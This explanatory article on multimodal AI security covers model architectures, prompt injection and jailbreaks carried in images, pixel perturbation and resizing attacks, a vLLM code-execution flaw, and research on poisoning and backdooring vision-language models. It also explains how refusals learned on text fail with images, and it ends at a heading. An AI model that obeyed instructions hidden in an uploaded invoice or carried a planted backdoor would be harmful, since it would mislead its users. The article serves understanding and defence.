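# Unimodal and multimodal generative models: how accepting several input types affects security and reliability

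## What separates unimodal from multimodal generative models

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality. A unimodal model takes in and produces a single modality. The early chatbots built on large language models, for example, read and wrote only text. A multimodal model handles more than one modality. The leading commercial assistants of late 2026 are multimodal because a user can give them a photograph along with a typed question, and some also accept sound recordings and video. They can do many jobs that a text-only model cannot. However, accepting more kinds of input also gives an attacker more places to supply material, and it introduces errors that can occur without an attacker, such as describing an object that is not in the picture.

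### What a generative model computes

Formally, the model estimates a conditional probability distribution, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour, until outputs like those in the training examples become probable. When someone uses the model, the system draws a sample from that distribution rather than looking up a stored answer.

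A language model does this in small steps. It works in tokens, most of which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to an input $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the input is an invoice with a request for a summary, and the reply so far reads "The total is", a good model puts most of the probability on the first digits of the amount on the invoice but leaves some on the wrong digits.

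Many image generators instead use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, using the prompt to guide each step, until a picture remains. The picture is still a sample, this time from $p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt})$.

A generative model samples its reply, so the same input can produce different replies on different runs. Developers can reduce this randomness, and often do for routine work. A model that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

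### Input types and output types

"Multimodal" covers quite different machines, and it helps to separate what a system accepts from what it produces.

| System | Accepts | Produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | Text | Text | Vicuna (2023) |
| Text-to-image generator | Text | Images | DALL-E (2021) |
| Vision-language model | Text, images | Text | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) |
| Model with several modalities in both directions | Text, images, sound | Text, images, sound | GPT-4o (2024) |

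For security, it is useful to define a multimodal model narrowly, as one that accepts several modalities as input. A text-to-image generator is multimodal in the broader sense because it handles both text and images, but an attacker can manipulate it only through text. A vision-language model is more exposed because it accepts images as well as text, even though it outputs only text.

Purely unimodal models are becoming rarer. Imagen 4 generates images from text prompts, but according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), it also accepts image files. *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, still has a separate heading for image, music and video generators, but it lists several newer models that produce images or video under the Gemini heading, alongside general assistants.

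A model can also differ from the product around it in what it accepts and produces. A product built on a text-only model can accept photographs if a separate program first extracts the printed words and passes them to the model. A product can also return pictures made by a separate tool when its model outputs only text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the company's flagship of September 2026, lists text as the model's only output but includes image generation among the tools it can call.

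### One invoice, two ways in

Suppose an accounts clerk uses an AI assistant to summarise supplier invoices. One day the clerk pastes the text of an invoice from an email into the chat. The next day a similar invoice arrives on paper, and the clerk uploads a photo of it. Both times, the clerk asks whom to pay, how much, and by when.

The pasted text reaches the model as characters, so an 8 remains an 8, and the clerk has had the chance to read everything the model receives. The photograph is a grid of colour values, which an encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors) has to process before the language model can use them. A crease in the paper can make the 8 look like a 3. Besides the figures, the photograph captures the letterhead, a stamp, handwriting in the margin, whatever lay on the desk, and any print too faint for the clerk to notice.

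A photograph of an invoice makes the problem worse, but pasting the invoice as plain text isn't safe either. The text can also contain a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the clerk, and people rarely read a long paste in full.

How much an extra input type enlarges the problem depends on what an attacker can do with it. An attacker outside the system cannot set the output directly, and can only choose part of the input to shift the distribution from which the output is drawn. Each additional input type adds another part to choose. Images also allow many changes too slight to see, while most changes to a letter in typed text are visible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small by present standards, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each of which an attacker can alter in this way.

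Extra input types also make a model harder to defend. A filter that scans typed messages for suspicious phrases cannot check photographs, so images need a separate filter. The number of input combinations to test grows faster than the number of input types. A model with $n$ input types has $2^n - 1$ possible combinations, which is 1 for text alone, 3 for text and images, and 15 for text, images, sound and video.

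Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker can put into the model. Output types affect the size of the harm, because they determine what the attacker gains once an attack has worked. A model that can speak can imitate a voice, and a model that writes text can also act through tools. The tools that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include a hosted shell, which runs commands, and computer use, in which the model operates a screen.

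### From text-only models to the assistants of late 2026

Programs that turned pictures into words existed well before chatbots. The captioning systems of the 2010s took an image with no instruction and produced a sentence about it. They did only that task and could not answer questions.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which can score how well any caption fits any image but is not itself a generative model. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image–text pairs so that vectors from matching pairs lie close together and vectors from mismatched pairs lie far apart. The image network turned out to matter most in the history of multimodal models, because other developers could attach it to a language model as a ready-made encoder.

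DeepMind's Flamingo followed in 2022. Its developers took Chinchilla, an existing language model trained only on text, and a vision encoder that they had trained in much the same way as CLIP. They froze the weights of both and trained only new layers that carry information from the encoder to the language model. Flamingo could take a sequence of text, images and video as input and answer in text.

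Such combinations then took far fewer resources to build. LLaVA, an open model released in 2023, joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, the text-only chatbot in the table above. Its first training stage used about 595,000 image–caption pairs, far fewer than CLIP's training did, and its second used about 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. In the same year, OpenAI made image input widely available with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that let ChatGPT users upload photographs and diagrams and ask about them. OpenAI did not publish its design. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus soon accepted images too.

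Google's models accepted several types of input before they could produce several types of output. The Gemini 1.5 models took text, images, audio and video but answered only in text, and the next two generations added image and speech output.

By late 2026, image input was standard among the leading general models, while support for audio and video still varied by developer. OpenAI lists text and images as inputs for GPT-6 Astra and marks audio and video as unsupported. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' pages, lists computer use among the successor's tools. Computer use normally relies on screenshots, so the model almost certainly accepts images too. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text-only output for the whole Claude line-up. TecAdmin reports the same for Claude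 Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November.

Google's models accept more input types. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists text, images, video, audio and PDF files as inputs and text as the output, and TecAdmin reports the same five inputs for the four Gemini 4 models released in October and November. A PDF is a container rather than a separate modality, since an invoice in that format may hold text, a scanned image of text, or both. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) promotes Gemini 4 Neon for spreadsheets, PDFs and high-resolution images.

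Accepting many types of input is no longer limited to expensive models. Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November as its smallest model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens. Meta claims it has a "native understanding of text, images, audio and video" in the announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

Anyone assessing an assistant has to check which inputs that particular deployment has enabled, because the listed inputs can differ between services. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists audio as an input to the model, which produces video. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, the page for a later version on Google's cloud platform, marks audio as unsupported. The difference may be due to the version or the platform.

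### The vocabulary of attacks

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can supply or alter what the system processes. For the clerk's assistant, this means the chat box and, once the employer allows uploads, every invoice photograph.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, the long first run on general data. It raises $p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{input})$ for harmful inputs, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. Refusal is a learned tendency, and it is not guaranteed to hold for inputs unlike the training examples.

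Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. A model's input can be divided into the developer's standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$, and the material $d$ that the user wants the model to process, so that the reply comes from $p(y \mid s, u, d)$. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who chooses $u$, and often $d$ as well, to make the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker may control only $d$, and places instructions there that the model follows against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, a clerk who tries to coax the assistant into giving forbidden advice is attempting a jailbreak, while the clerk is the victim of a prompt injection if a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice to report a different bank account.

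The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for defence because a filter for harmful content may catch the reply to a successful jailbreak. A successful injection may instead produce a polite, well-formed summary with one wrong account number, which such a filter will not catch. Attackers can use pictures in either attack.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, an attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show whether slightly changing the brightness of each pixel in an image would make a chosen output more or less probable. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Anyone can have white-box access to an open model such as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, which accepts text and images and can be downloaded under a licence that permits use and modification. The flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic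 and Google released in November 2026 are closed, as TecAdmin notes, and outsiders can reach them only through the companies' interfaces. However, an attack built on an open model may also work on a closed one, which is known as transfer.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The number means little without the judge and the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability $q$ and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

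$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q$ at 2 per cent and 50 tries, the formula gives about 64 per cent. One researcher could therefore truthfully report 2 per cent for this model while another reports 64 per cent. Real attackers may do better than the formula predicts, since they can learn from each failure and change the next attempt.

The choice of judge can change the figure just as much. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases will count a rambling, useless reply as a success, but a human reader would not. Injections are often easier to score. In the invoice case, a program only has to compare the account number in the summary with the one the supplier should have given. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the reply would help a person do harm, and careful judges can disagree about that.

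## How images and sound enter a language model, and where an attacker can reach them

When the clerk uploads a photograph of an invoice, several pieces of software and usually another neural network process the file before its contents reach the language model. Each of them changes or discards something. LLaVA-1.5, the improved version of LLaVA from October 2023, is the easiest system to follow because its developers published both the design and the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their current models, so the numbers below are for LLaVA-1.5, and those for commercial systems will differ.

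### One photograph, from file to tokens

The software first decodes the file. A JPEG stores a picture in compressed form, and a decoder turns it back into a grid of colour values. A phone photograph of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels has about 36.6 million of these values, three per pixel.

The encoder cannot take that many pixels, so the software shrinks the picture. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which is under 1 per cent of the pixels in the phone photograph. If an A4 invoice fills the frame, 10-point digits end up three or four pixels tall, too small to reliably tell an 8 from a 3. Because the input is square, CLIP's own preparation step scales the shorter side to fit and keeps only the central square, cutting off the top and bottom of an upright page. Other systems add a blank border and keep the whole page.

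Later systems cut a large image into tiles to keep small text legible. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, describes a variant that splits the image into a grid and encodes each part separately. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, can cover a 672 by 672 pixel image with four tiles and add a reduced copy of the whole, so it encodes five images instead of one.

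Within each 336 by 336 picture, the encoder works on square patches 14 pixels wide:

$$\frac{336}{14} \times \frac{336}{14} = 24 \times 24 = 576$$

Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of attention, which recomputes each vector as a weighted mixture of all of them, so the vector for a patch showing the left half of a digit can include information about the right half. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which modifies the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, reports 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model.

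The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own vectors for words are longer (4,096 numbers in the smaller model) and represent meaning differently. The projector translates between them. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the set of patch vectors and $H_v$ is the set of image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear step between them.

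The image tokens then go into the sequence before the typed instruction. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats this arrangement as the minimal template for the field. The model still writes its reply one token at a time, but the reply now comes from $p(y \mid h_1, \dots, h_{576}, x)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$, where $h_1, \dots, h_{576}$ are the image tokens and $x$ is the question.

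If the clerk's question takes 15 tokens, the photograph supplies 576 of the 591 tokens combined. Image tokens also matter for security because, unlike text tokens, they are not limited to a fixed list of vectors. Each vector on that list, which has about 32,000 entries in LLaVA-1.5, corresponds to a string that a person or a filter can read. An image token can fall anywhere in the same space, including far from every word.

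Tiling an image multiplies the number of tokens. *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding redundant image tokens, uses 2,880 tokens for a 672 by 672 image, five times LLaVA-1.5's 576. Because every additional token adds computation, some methods discard most of them. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) proposes a method that keeps 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, so the model may answer from as little as a ninth of what the encoder produced.

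LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen in both training stages. They trained only the projector in the first stage, then the projector and the language model together in the second. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Many groups copied the approach because it takes so little computing time. As a result, many models share the same few encoders and any weaknesses those encoders have.

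### What CLIP's training rewards

To see what such an encoder preserves, it helps to write out the objective behind it. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of image–caption pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector for its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that the dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how well image $i$ fits caption $j$. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

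$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of the $N$ captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in fit affect those probabilities. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 1024 \approx 6.9$, and perfect matching brings it close to zero.

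The formula does not measure whether a caption is true. The right caption is the one that came with the image, and CLIP's images and captions both came from the internet. The loss also rewards only details that help tell captions apart. A web caption for an invoice might say "scanned invoice" but is unlikely to list the account number, so training does little to make the encoder preserve each digit.

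### Other ways to join the two

Projection is one of several designs. The main alternatives differ in where image information enters the language model and how much of it the model receives.

| Design | Example | How the image reaches the language model | Vectors or codes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Translated patch vectors join the text sequence | 576 |
| Cross-attention | Flamingo (2022) | Added layers inside the language model draw on image vectors kept outside the sequence | 64 |
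| Query module | BLIP-2 (2023) | A small network condenses the image, and its output joins the text sequence | 32 |
| Joint training from the start | Chameleon (2024) | The image becomes codes from a fixed list, in one sequence with the text | 1,024 |

Flamingo's added layers sit between the frozen layers of the language model. Each one updates a text vector $x$ using the image vectors $z$:

$$x' = x + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttention}(x, z)$$

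The gate $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the image initially has no effect and the language model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then opens the gate as far as this improves the model's fit to the data.

BLIP-2, from the software company Salesforce, puts a small network between the encoder and the language model. The network has 32 learned query vectors, which use attention to gather information from the patch vectors. It outputs 32 vectors whatever the size of the image, which saves a great deal of computation but leaves little room for the detail in a dense page of figures.

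Meta trained Chameleon from the beginning as a single network on sequences that mix text and image codes, rather than adding image input to a separately trained language model. A tokenizer converts a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 codes, each from a list of 8,192. Because the network is trained on these codes along with text, it can produce images as well as accept them. Companies have since called many models "natively" multimodal, but readers can infer little about a model's design from the term. Meta uses it for Llama 4, which mixes text and image tokens from early in training but still has a separate vision encoder derived from CLIP.

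Attack results on these four systems cannot show which design is safest, because the systems also differ in size, data and training. In their March 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur say only that fusion designs may vary in susceptibility. But the design does affect an attacker's access. If a company builds a closed model around a public encoder, an attacker who identifies the encoder has white-box access to it and black-box access to the rest of the system. Jain et al. call this a gray-box setting.

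### Sound and video

A sound recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. Most systems first convert it to a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of each frequency band at each moment. The remaining steps resemble those for images. The encoder in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors, and several open audio models pass its output through a projector into a language model. Other models use a tokenizer that converts sound into codes from a fixed list, much as Chameleon does with images.

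A developer can also have a separate program transcribe the speech and give the language model only the text. The transcript omits tone of voice, background noise and music, so an attacker cannot use them. The speaker's words still reach the model, but a text filter can check them first. An audio model that takes in the sound directly receives the extra information, but without a transcript for the filter to check.

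Video usually enters a model as a selection of still frames, sometimes with the soundtrack. *Don't Ask the LLM* follows a standard test setting for the model Video-LLaVA, which uses eight frames per video at 256 tokens each, for a total of 2,048. *Script* samples 64 frames and uses 10,816 tokens. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so even the larger sample leaves out more than 96 per cent. A frame that a human viewer sees only for an instant can be one of the few that the model receives.

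### What an attacker can do at each stage

Software decodes an image or audio file before any neural network processes it, and an attack at this stage exploits ordinary software flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US government's public vulnerability database, describes a serious case in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. When someone sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that an intruder has to guess them, and the leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leak with a second flaw, in a JPEG2000 decoder, to run commands on the server.

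Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because exploiting it takes no login and no action by a user. According to Mondoo's *A chain of vulnerabilities in vLLM allow Remote Code Execution (RCE)*, the attacker only had to submit the address of a malicious video, and servers not running a video model were unaffected. The flaw is an unusually clear example of an added input type creating a risk that a text-only deployment did not have. Safety training had no bearing on the attack, which succeeded before the model produced any text. vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. This is the easiest kind of multimodal weakness to repair, because a software update removes it completely.

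An attacker can exploit resizing with an image that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once the software shrinks it. An attacker can also target the encoder by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice, which shifts the vectors the encoder produces. Writing an instruction in the picture requires no such calculations, and a capable model will read it and may follow it.

Attackers can also exploit the vector space that images and text share. "Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings" describes an attack that alters an image until its vector lies close to that of an unrelated text. A person still sees the original subject, but any component that relies on the vector treats the image as something else. The attack can therefore mislead both the model and any filter that uses such vectors to compare images with descriptions of forbidden content.

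All of these attacks require the attacker to get an input into the running system. Someone who can alter the training data can make the model fail later without sending it any input themselves.

### Poisoned image–caption pairs

CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions from the web, far too many to check by hand. Anyone who can publish a captioned picture might therefore place material in a future training set. Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*.

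Researchers tested two attacks on an open-source version of CLIP. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image and a false label for it, then adds copies of that image to the training data with captions that fit the false label. The attack succeeds if the trained model assigns the false label to that image, for example by labeling a certain photograph of a dog as a basketball. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch of pixels to many different training images and pairs them with captions for a chosen label. The attack succeeds if the trained model assigns that label to any image with the patch.

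Contrastive training complicates the attack because the network can match an image to a false caption by moving either one's vector towards the other's, and only moving the image's vector helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the image with a variety of captions, since training can move one image vector more easily than all the captions' vectors.

The researchers trained 32 models to test targeted poisoning. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time, although there were 1,000 possible labels. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million in another dataset, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The backdoor needed more poisoned data, and worked half the time when 0.01 per cent of the 3 million pairs, or about 300, were poisoned. None of the attacked models was significantly less accurate on ordinary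 images, so a routine accuracy test would not have detected the attacks.

The backdoor also changed how the encoder represented images. Two unrelated natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78, which means the patch outweighed most of what was in the picture.

The same fractions of CLIP's 400 million pairs would be 400 pairs for targeted poisoning and 40,000 for a backdoor. But Carlini and Terzis did not train at that scale, and their results give some reason for caution about extrapolating. They conclude that the larger of their two datasets was not much harder to poison, yet poisoning the same fraction, 0.0001 per cent, succeeded half as often there. The datasets differ in more than size, so the cause isn't clear.

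A poisoned encoder does not automatically produce a poisoned chatbot. Carlini and Terzis tested image labelling, in which the model compares an image vector with caption vectors, whereas LLaVA discards the caption network and trains a projector on the image vectors. Carlini and Terzis also ran a test closer to LLaVA's setup, in which they trained a simple classifier on the image vectors. Targeted poisoning carried over to the classifier, but some backdoors that had worked with the captions did not. Liu and Zhang (2025), as summarised by Jain and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They planted a backdoor in a vision encoder trained without labels, and the vision-language models built on it then described things that were not in the image.

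Later work has improved the attacks and moved them to other stages of training. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) focuses on the captions. Earlier attackers often swapped in generic text that fitted the image badly, but this method generates captions consistent with the rest of the scene. Its highest poisoning success rate was 95.83 per cent.

An attacker can make a generative model do more than output a wrong label. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes poisoned training pairs in which the caption correctly describes what a person sees, but the image has been slightly altered so that its vectors resemble those of a different subject. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to attach the caption's claims to that other subject. It may then misidentify a politician, or answer an innocent question about a product with a persuasive but false account. An inspector can't detect the attack by reading the captions,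 because each one matches its picture, whereas with text-only training data the inspector could at least read everything the model learns from.

Instruction examples are fewer than web captions but more attractive to attackers, because developers often take them from third parties. In *Phantasia* (2026), the attacker adds poisoned examples so that a trigger makes the model answer a question the attacker has chosen about the image. The answer is hard to spot because it mentions real objects in the image. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 73.07 per cent of visual questions but only 20.42 per cent of captioning tasks. Tripling the number of examples barely changed the success rates, which rose to 73.27 and 20.51 per cent. *DPOison-VL* (2026) extends poisoning to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

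Poisoning can also threaten confidentiality. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker tries to make a model reveal other people's training examples. The researchers chose 100 targets among 200,000 training samples and made 100 poisoned samples for each. The extraction rate in three vision-language models rose from 1–7 per cent to 98 per cent, with no loss of validation accuracy. The 10,000 poisoned samples equalled 5 per cent of the training set. Someone who supplies a company's fine-tuning data could plausibly add that many, but a stranger posting pictures on the web is much less likely to be able to.

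Developers can screen their data for poisoned samples, with mixed results. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the security of multimodal models, tested several screens on poisoned data for image generators. One screen, which scored how well each caption fit its image, detected 77.2 per cent of poisoned samples but wrongly flagged 19 per cent of clean ones. At that rate, screening 400 million image-caption pairs would discard around 76 million good ones. Another screen, which compared visual features, caught every sample from one attack but 26 per cent of those from another, so its value depends on guessing the attacker's method in advance.

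### How much room an image leaves for variation

Researchers often explain the attraction of images to attackers by counting. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ different forms. Picking out one of them takes

$$20 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 332 \text{ bits}$$

where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A 336 by 336 image has three colour values per pixel and normally stores each in 8 bits:

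$$336 \times 336 \times 3 \times 8 = 2{,}709{,}504 \text{ bits}$$

The image can therefore hold about 8,000 times as many bits. Most of those settings produce meaningless speckle, but the gap stays large even if the attacker is limited to changes nobody would notice, such as moving each colour value at most one step up or down on its scale of 256. With three options per value, the capacity is still $338{,}688 \times \log_2 3$, or about 537,000 bits.

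By these numbers, an attacker has far more freedom with an image than with a short message. But vulnerability depends on how many of the possible images lead to a harmful output and how easily an attacker can find one. The bit count measures neither, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a more vulnerable model. For example, if a model accepted an image but ignored it completely, the attacker would still control 2.7 million bits, but changing them would have no effect on the reply.

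The comparison also understates how much a text input can hold, because it uses a short message. About 163,000 tokens of text hold as many bits as the image, and several current models accept inputs that long.

Chameleon shows why capacity alone doesn't determine risk. Its tokenizer reduces a 512 by 512 image from 6.3 million bits to 1,024 codes of 13 bits each, or 13,312 bits in all. An attack that uses readable words could still get through, because a 20-token instruction, such as one telling the model to change an account number, fits into 332 bits. Abundant capacity matters more for attacks that rely on many tiny changes to pixels, where the attacker also benefits from being able to adjust each value gradually and calculate whether raising or lowering it helps.

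### Two maps of the attacks

Sun and colleagues apply information theory to the whole system. They start from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

In telecommunications, $C$ is the capacity, $B$ the bandwidth, $S$ the signal power and $N$ the noise power. Sun and colleagues reinterpret these terms for a multimodal model. The signal is the meaningful content the model can extract, noise is anything that distorts it, and bandwidth describes how information flows between the model and the rest of the system, such as its tools and memory. In their scheme, a pixel perturbation raises $N$. Moving harmful text into an image lowers $S$, because the model recognises the harm less clearly there. A prompt injection that misdirects an agent lowers the effective $B$. They sort 229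 papers this way, with 83 under noise, 42 under signal and 104 under bandwidth.

They call the theorem an "interpretive abstraction", and it should be read only as that. In the original formula, only the power of the noise matters, so random grain and a carefully computed perturbation of the same power give the same $C$. Yet a model usually tolerates the grain and may fail completely on the perturbation. Lowering $S$ is also an odd description of text hidden in a picture, because such an injection works only if the model reads the text clearly. The scheme is useful in practice because it separates weaknesses inside the model from weaknesses in the connections around it. For example, a clerk's employer can't retrain a commercial model but can decide whether it may change payment details.

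Jain and colleagues group attacks by the attacker's goal, which makes their classification easier to apply to a real deployment. They analyse 65 works in detail.

| Family | What it could mean for the clerk | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The summary gives the wrong total | 20 |
| Safety and jailbreak | A clerk uses a picture to get advice the assistant should refuse | 21 |
| Control and injection | Print in the photograph makes the assistant report another account | 14 |
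| Poisoning and backdoor | A certain stamp triggers a reply planted during training | 11 |

The counts add up to 66 because one work belongs to two families. The families also share techniques. For example, an attacker could use a pixel perturbation for any of the first three. The survey therefore adds a second classification by underlying weakness, which includes flaws inherited from encoders, poor alignment between modalities, and the tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. This tendency is hard to remove because the assistant is useful only if it follows instructions.

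Of the 65 works, 36 assume that the attacker has only black-box access, so a company can't rely on secrecy about its model to keep attackers out. But this count reflects what researchers chose to study and doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed.

Sound and video get far less attention than images. Of the 65 works, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio and 4 specifically target video. Jain and colleagues interpret this as uneven research coverage and do not infer that any modality is riskier than another. Their selection rules may explain part of the imbalance, since research on audio models is comparatively young and the rules excluded preprints that had not passed peer review.

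In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed attacks involving sound and video, and found earlier reviews that each covered only one type of attack. Only three of the 25 entries in their table of adversarial attacks target multimodal language models. Most of the others target speech or speaker recognition, where a successful attack produces a wrong transcript or the wrong identity. Those results show that attackers can mislead networks that process sound, but they are much less informative about what happens when such a network feeds a general assistant that can answer questions and use tools.

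## Why safety training on text protects images less well

A vision-language model may refuse a harmful request typed alone but answer it when the user attaches a picture, even a blank one. This failure comes from how developers build these models, and it can occur without poisoned training data or carefully computed pixels. Many open models start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests in text, and the training that adds image input contains little safety material. Protection against harmful pictures therefore has to carry over from text. Since 2024, several groups have measured how much of this protection carries over and tested explanations for why some of it does not.

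### How a picture can slip past a refusal learned on text

When a model processes a request, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. Researchers usually study the last token's activation because the model computes the first word of its reply from it. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in text-only models depends largely on a single direction in the space of these vectors, and that suppressing it made the models comply. Zou, Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to images in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025).

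Let $\mu(D)$ be the mean last-token activation, at some layer, over a set of inputs $D$. Two differences of means then describe the problem:

$$s = \mu(\text{safe text}) - \mu(\text{unsafe text})$$

$$m = \mu(\text{unsafe requests with images}) - \mu(\text{the same requests with captions})$$

The vector $s$ points from unsafe requests towards safe ones, and $m$ is the shift that images cause. In one of the two sets, captions replace the images, so that the sets differ mainly in modality. If $m$ points partly along $s$, attaching an image makes an unsafe request look more like a safe one.

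An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of several thousand, a boundary fitted on text classified any activation with a first coordinate below 2 as unsafe, and every image added the shift $m = (3, 5)$.

| Request | As text | With an image | Side of the boundary with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (4, 1) | (7, 6) | Safe |
| Unsafe | (0, 1) | (3, 6) | Safe |

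Here the shift is $s = (4, 0)$, which moves the unsafe request across the boundary although its content is the same. Only the first coordinate of the shift affects whether the request crosses. A shift of $(0, 5)$ would be just as visible to a researcher comparing images with text, but it would not move the request across the boundary. The second coordinate can hold everything the model has inferred about the picture, so a model may describe a scene accurately and still fail to refuse.

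Researchers fit this line by training a classifier on a real model's activations. The line is not part of the model, and it may or may not match whatever the model uses to decide.

### Safety lost while learning to see

An earlier, simpler explanation is that further training on images changes a language model's weights and may undo some of its safety training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the VLGuard safety dataset, tested this by giving the same text, without images, to vision-language models and the language models they were built on.

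LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 6.45 per cent of a set of 500 harmful instructions, compared with 3.28 per cent for Vicuna, the language model inside it. On 200 unsafe questions from another test, XSTest, the rate rose from 9.5 to 26.5 per cent. For MiniGPT-v2, the rate on the harmful instructions rose from 0 to 19.04 per cent. But LLaVA also answered 91.2 per cent of the harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 74 per cent for Vicuna, so part of the change was a greater readiness to answer in general. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase was counted as compliance, which probably inflates these figures somewhat.

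Zong and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. An automatic classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe, and they retrained the model without them. In the smaller model, compliance on the XSTest questions fell from 26.5 to 22.5 per cent, a difference of eight questions, and stayed far above Vicuna's 9.5. In the 13B model, the same cleaning removed most of the increase. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it is causal evidence that the flagged examples produced some of the increase, though clearly not most of it in the smaller model.

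Other groups have since disputed how much forgetting matters. Zou and colleagues cite two studies in which the language model lost very little of its safety after visual training. Forgetting also cannot explain a gap that appears when a researcher adds or removes the image without changing the model's weights.

### The same weights, with and without a picture

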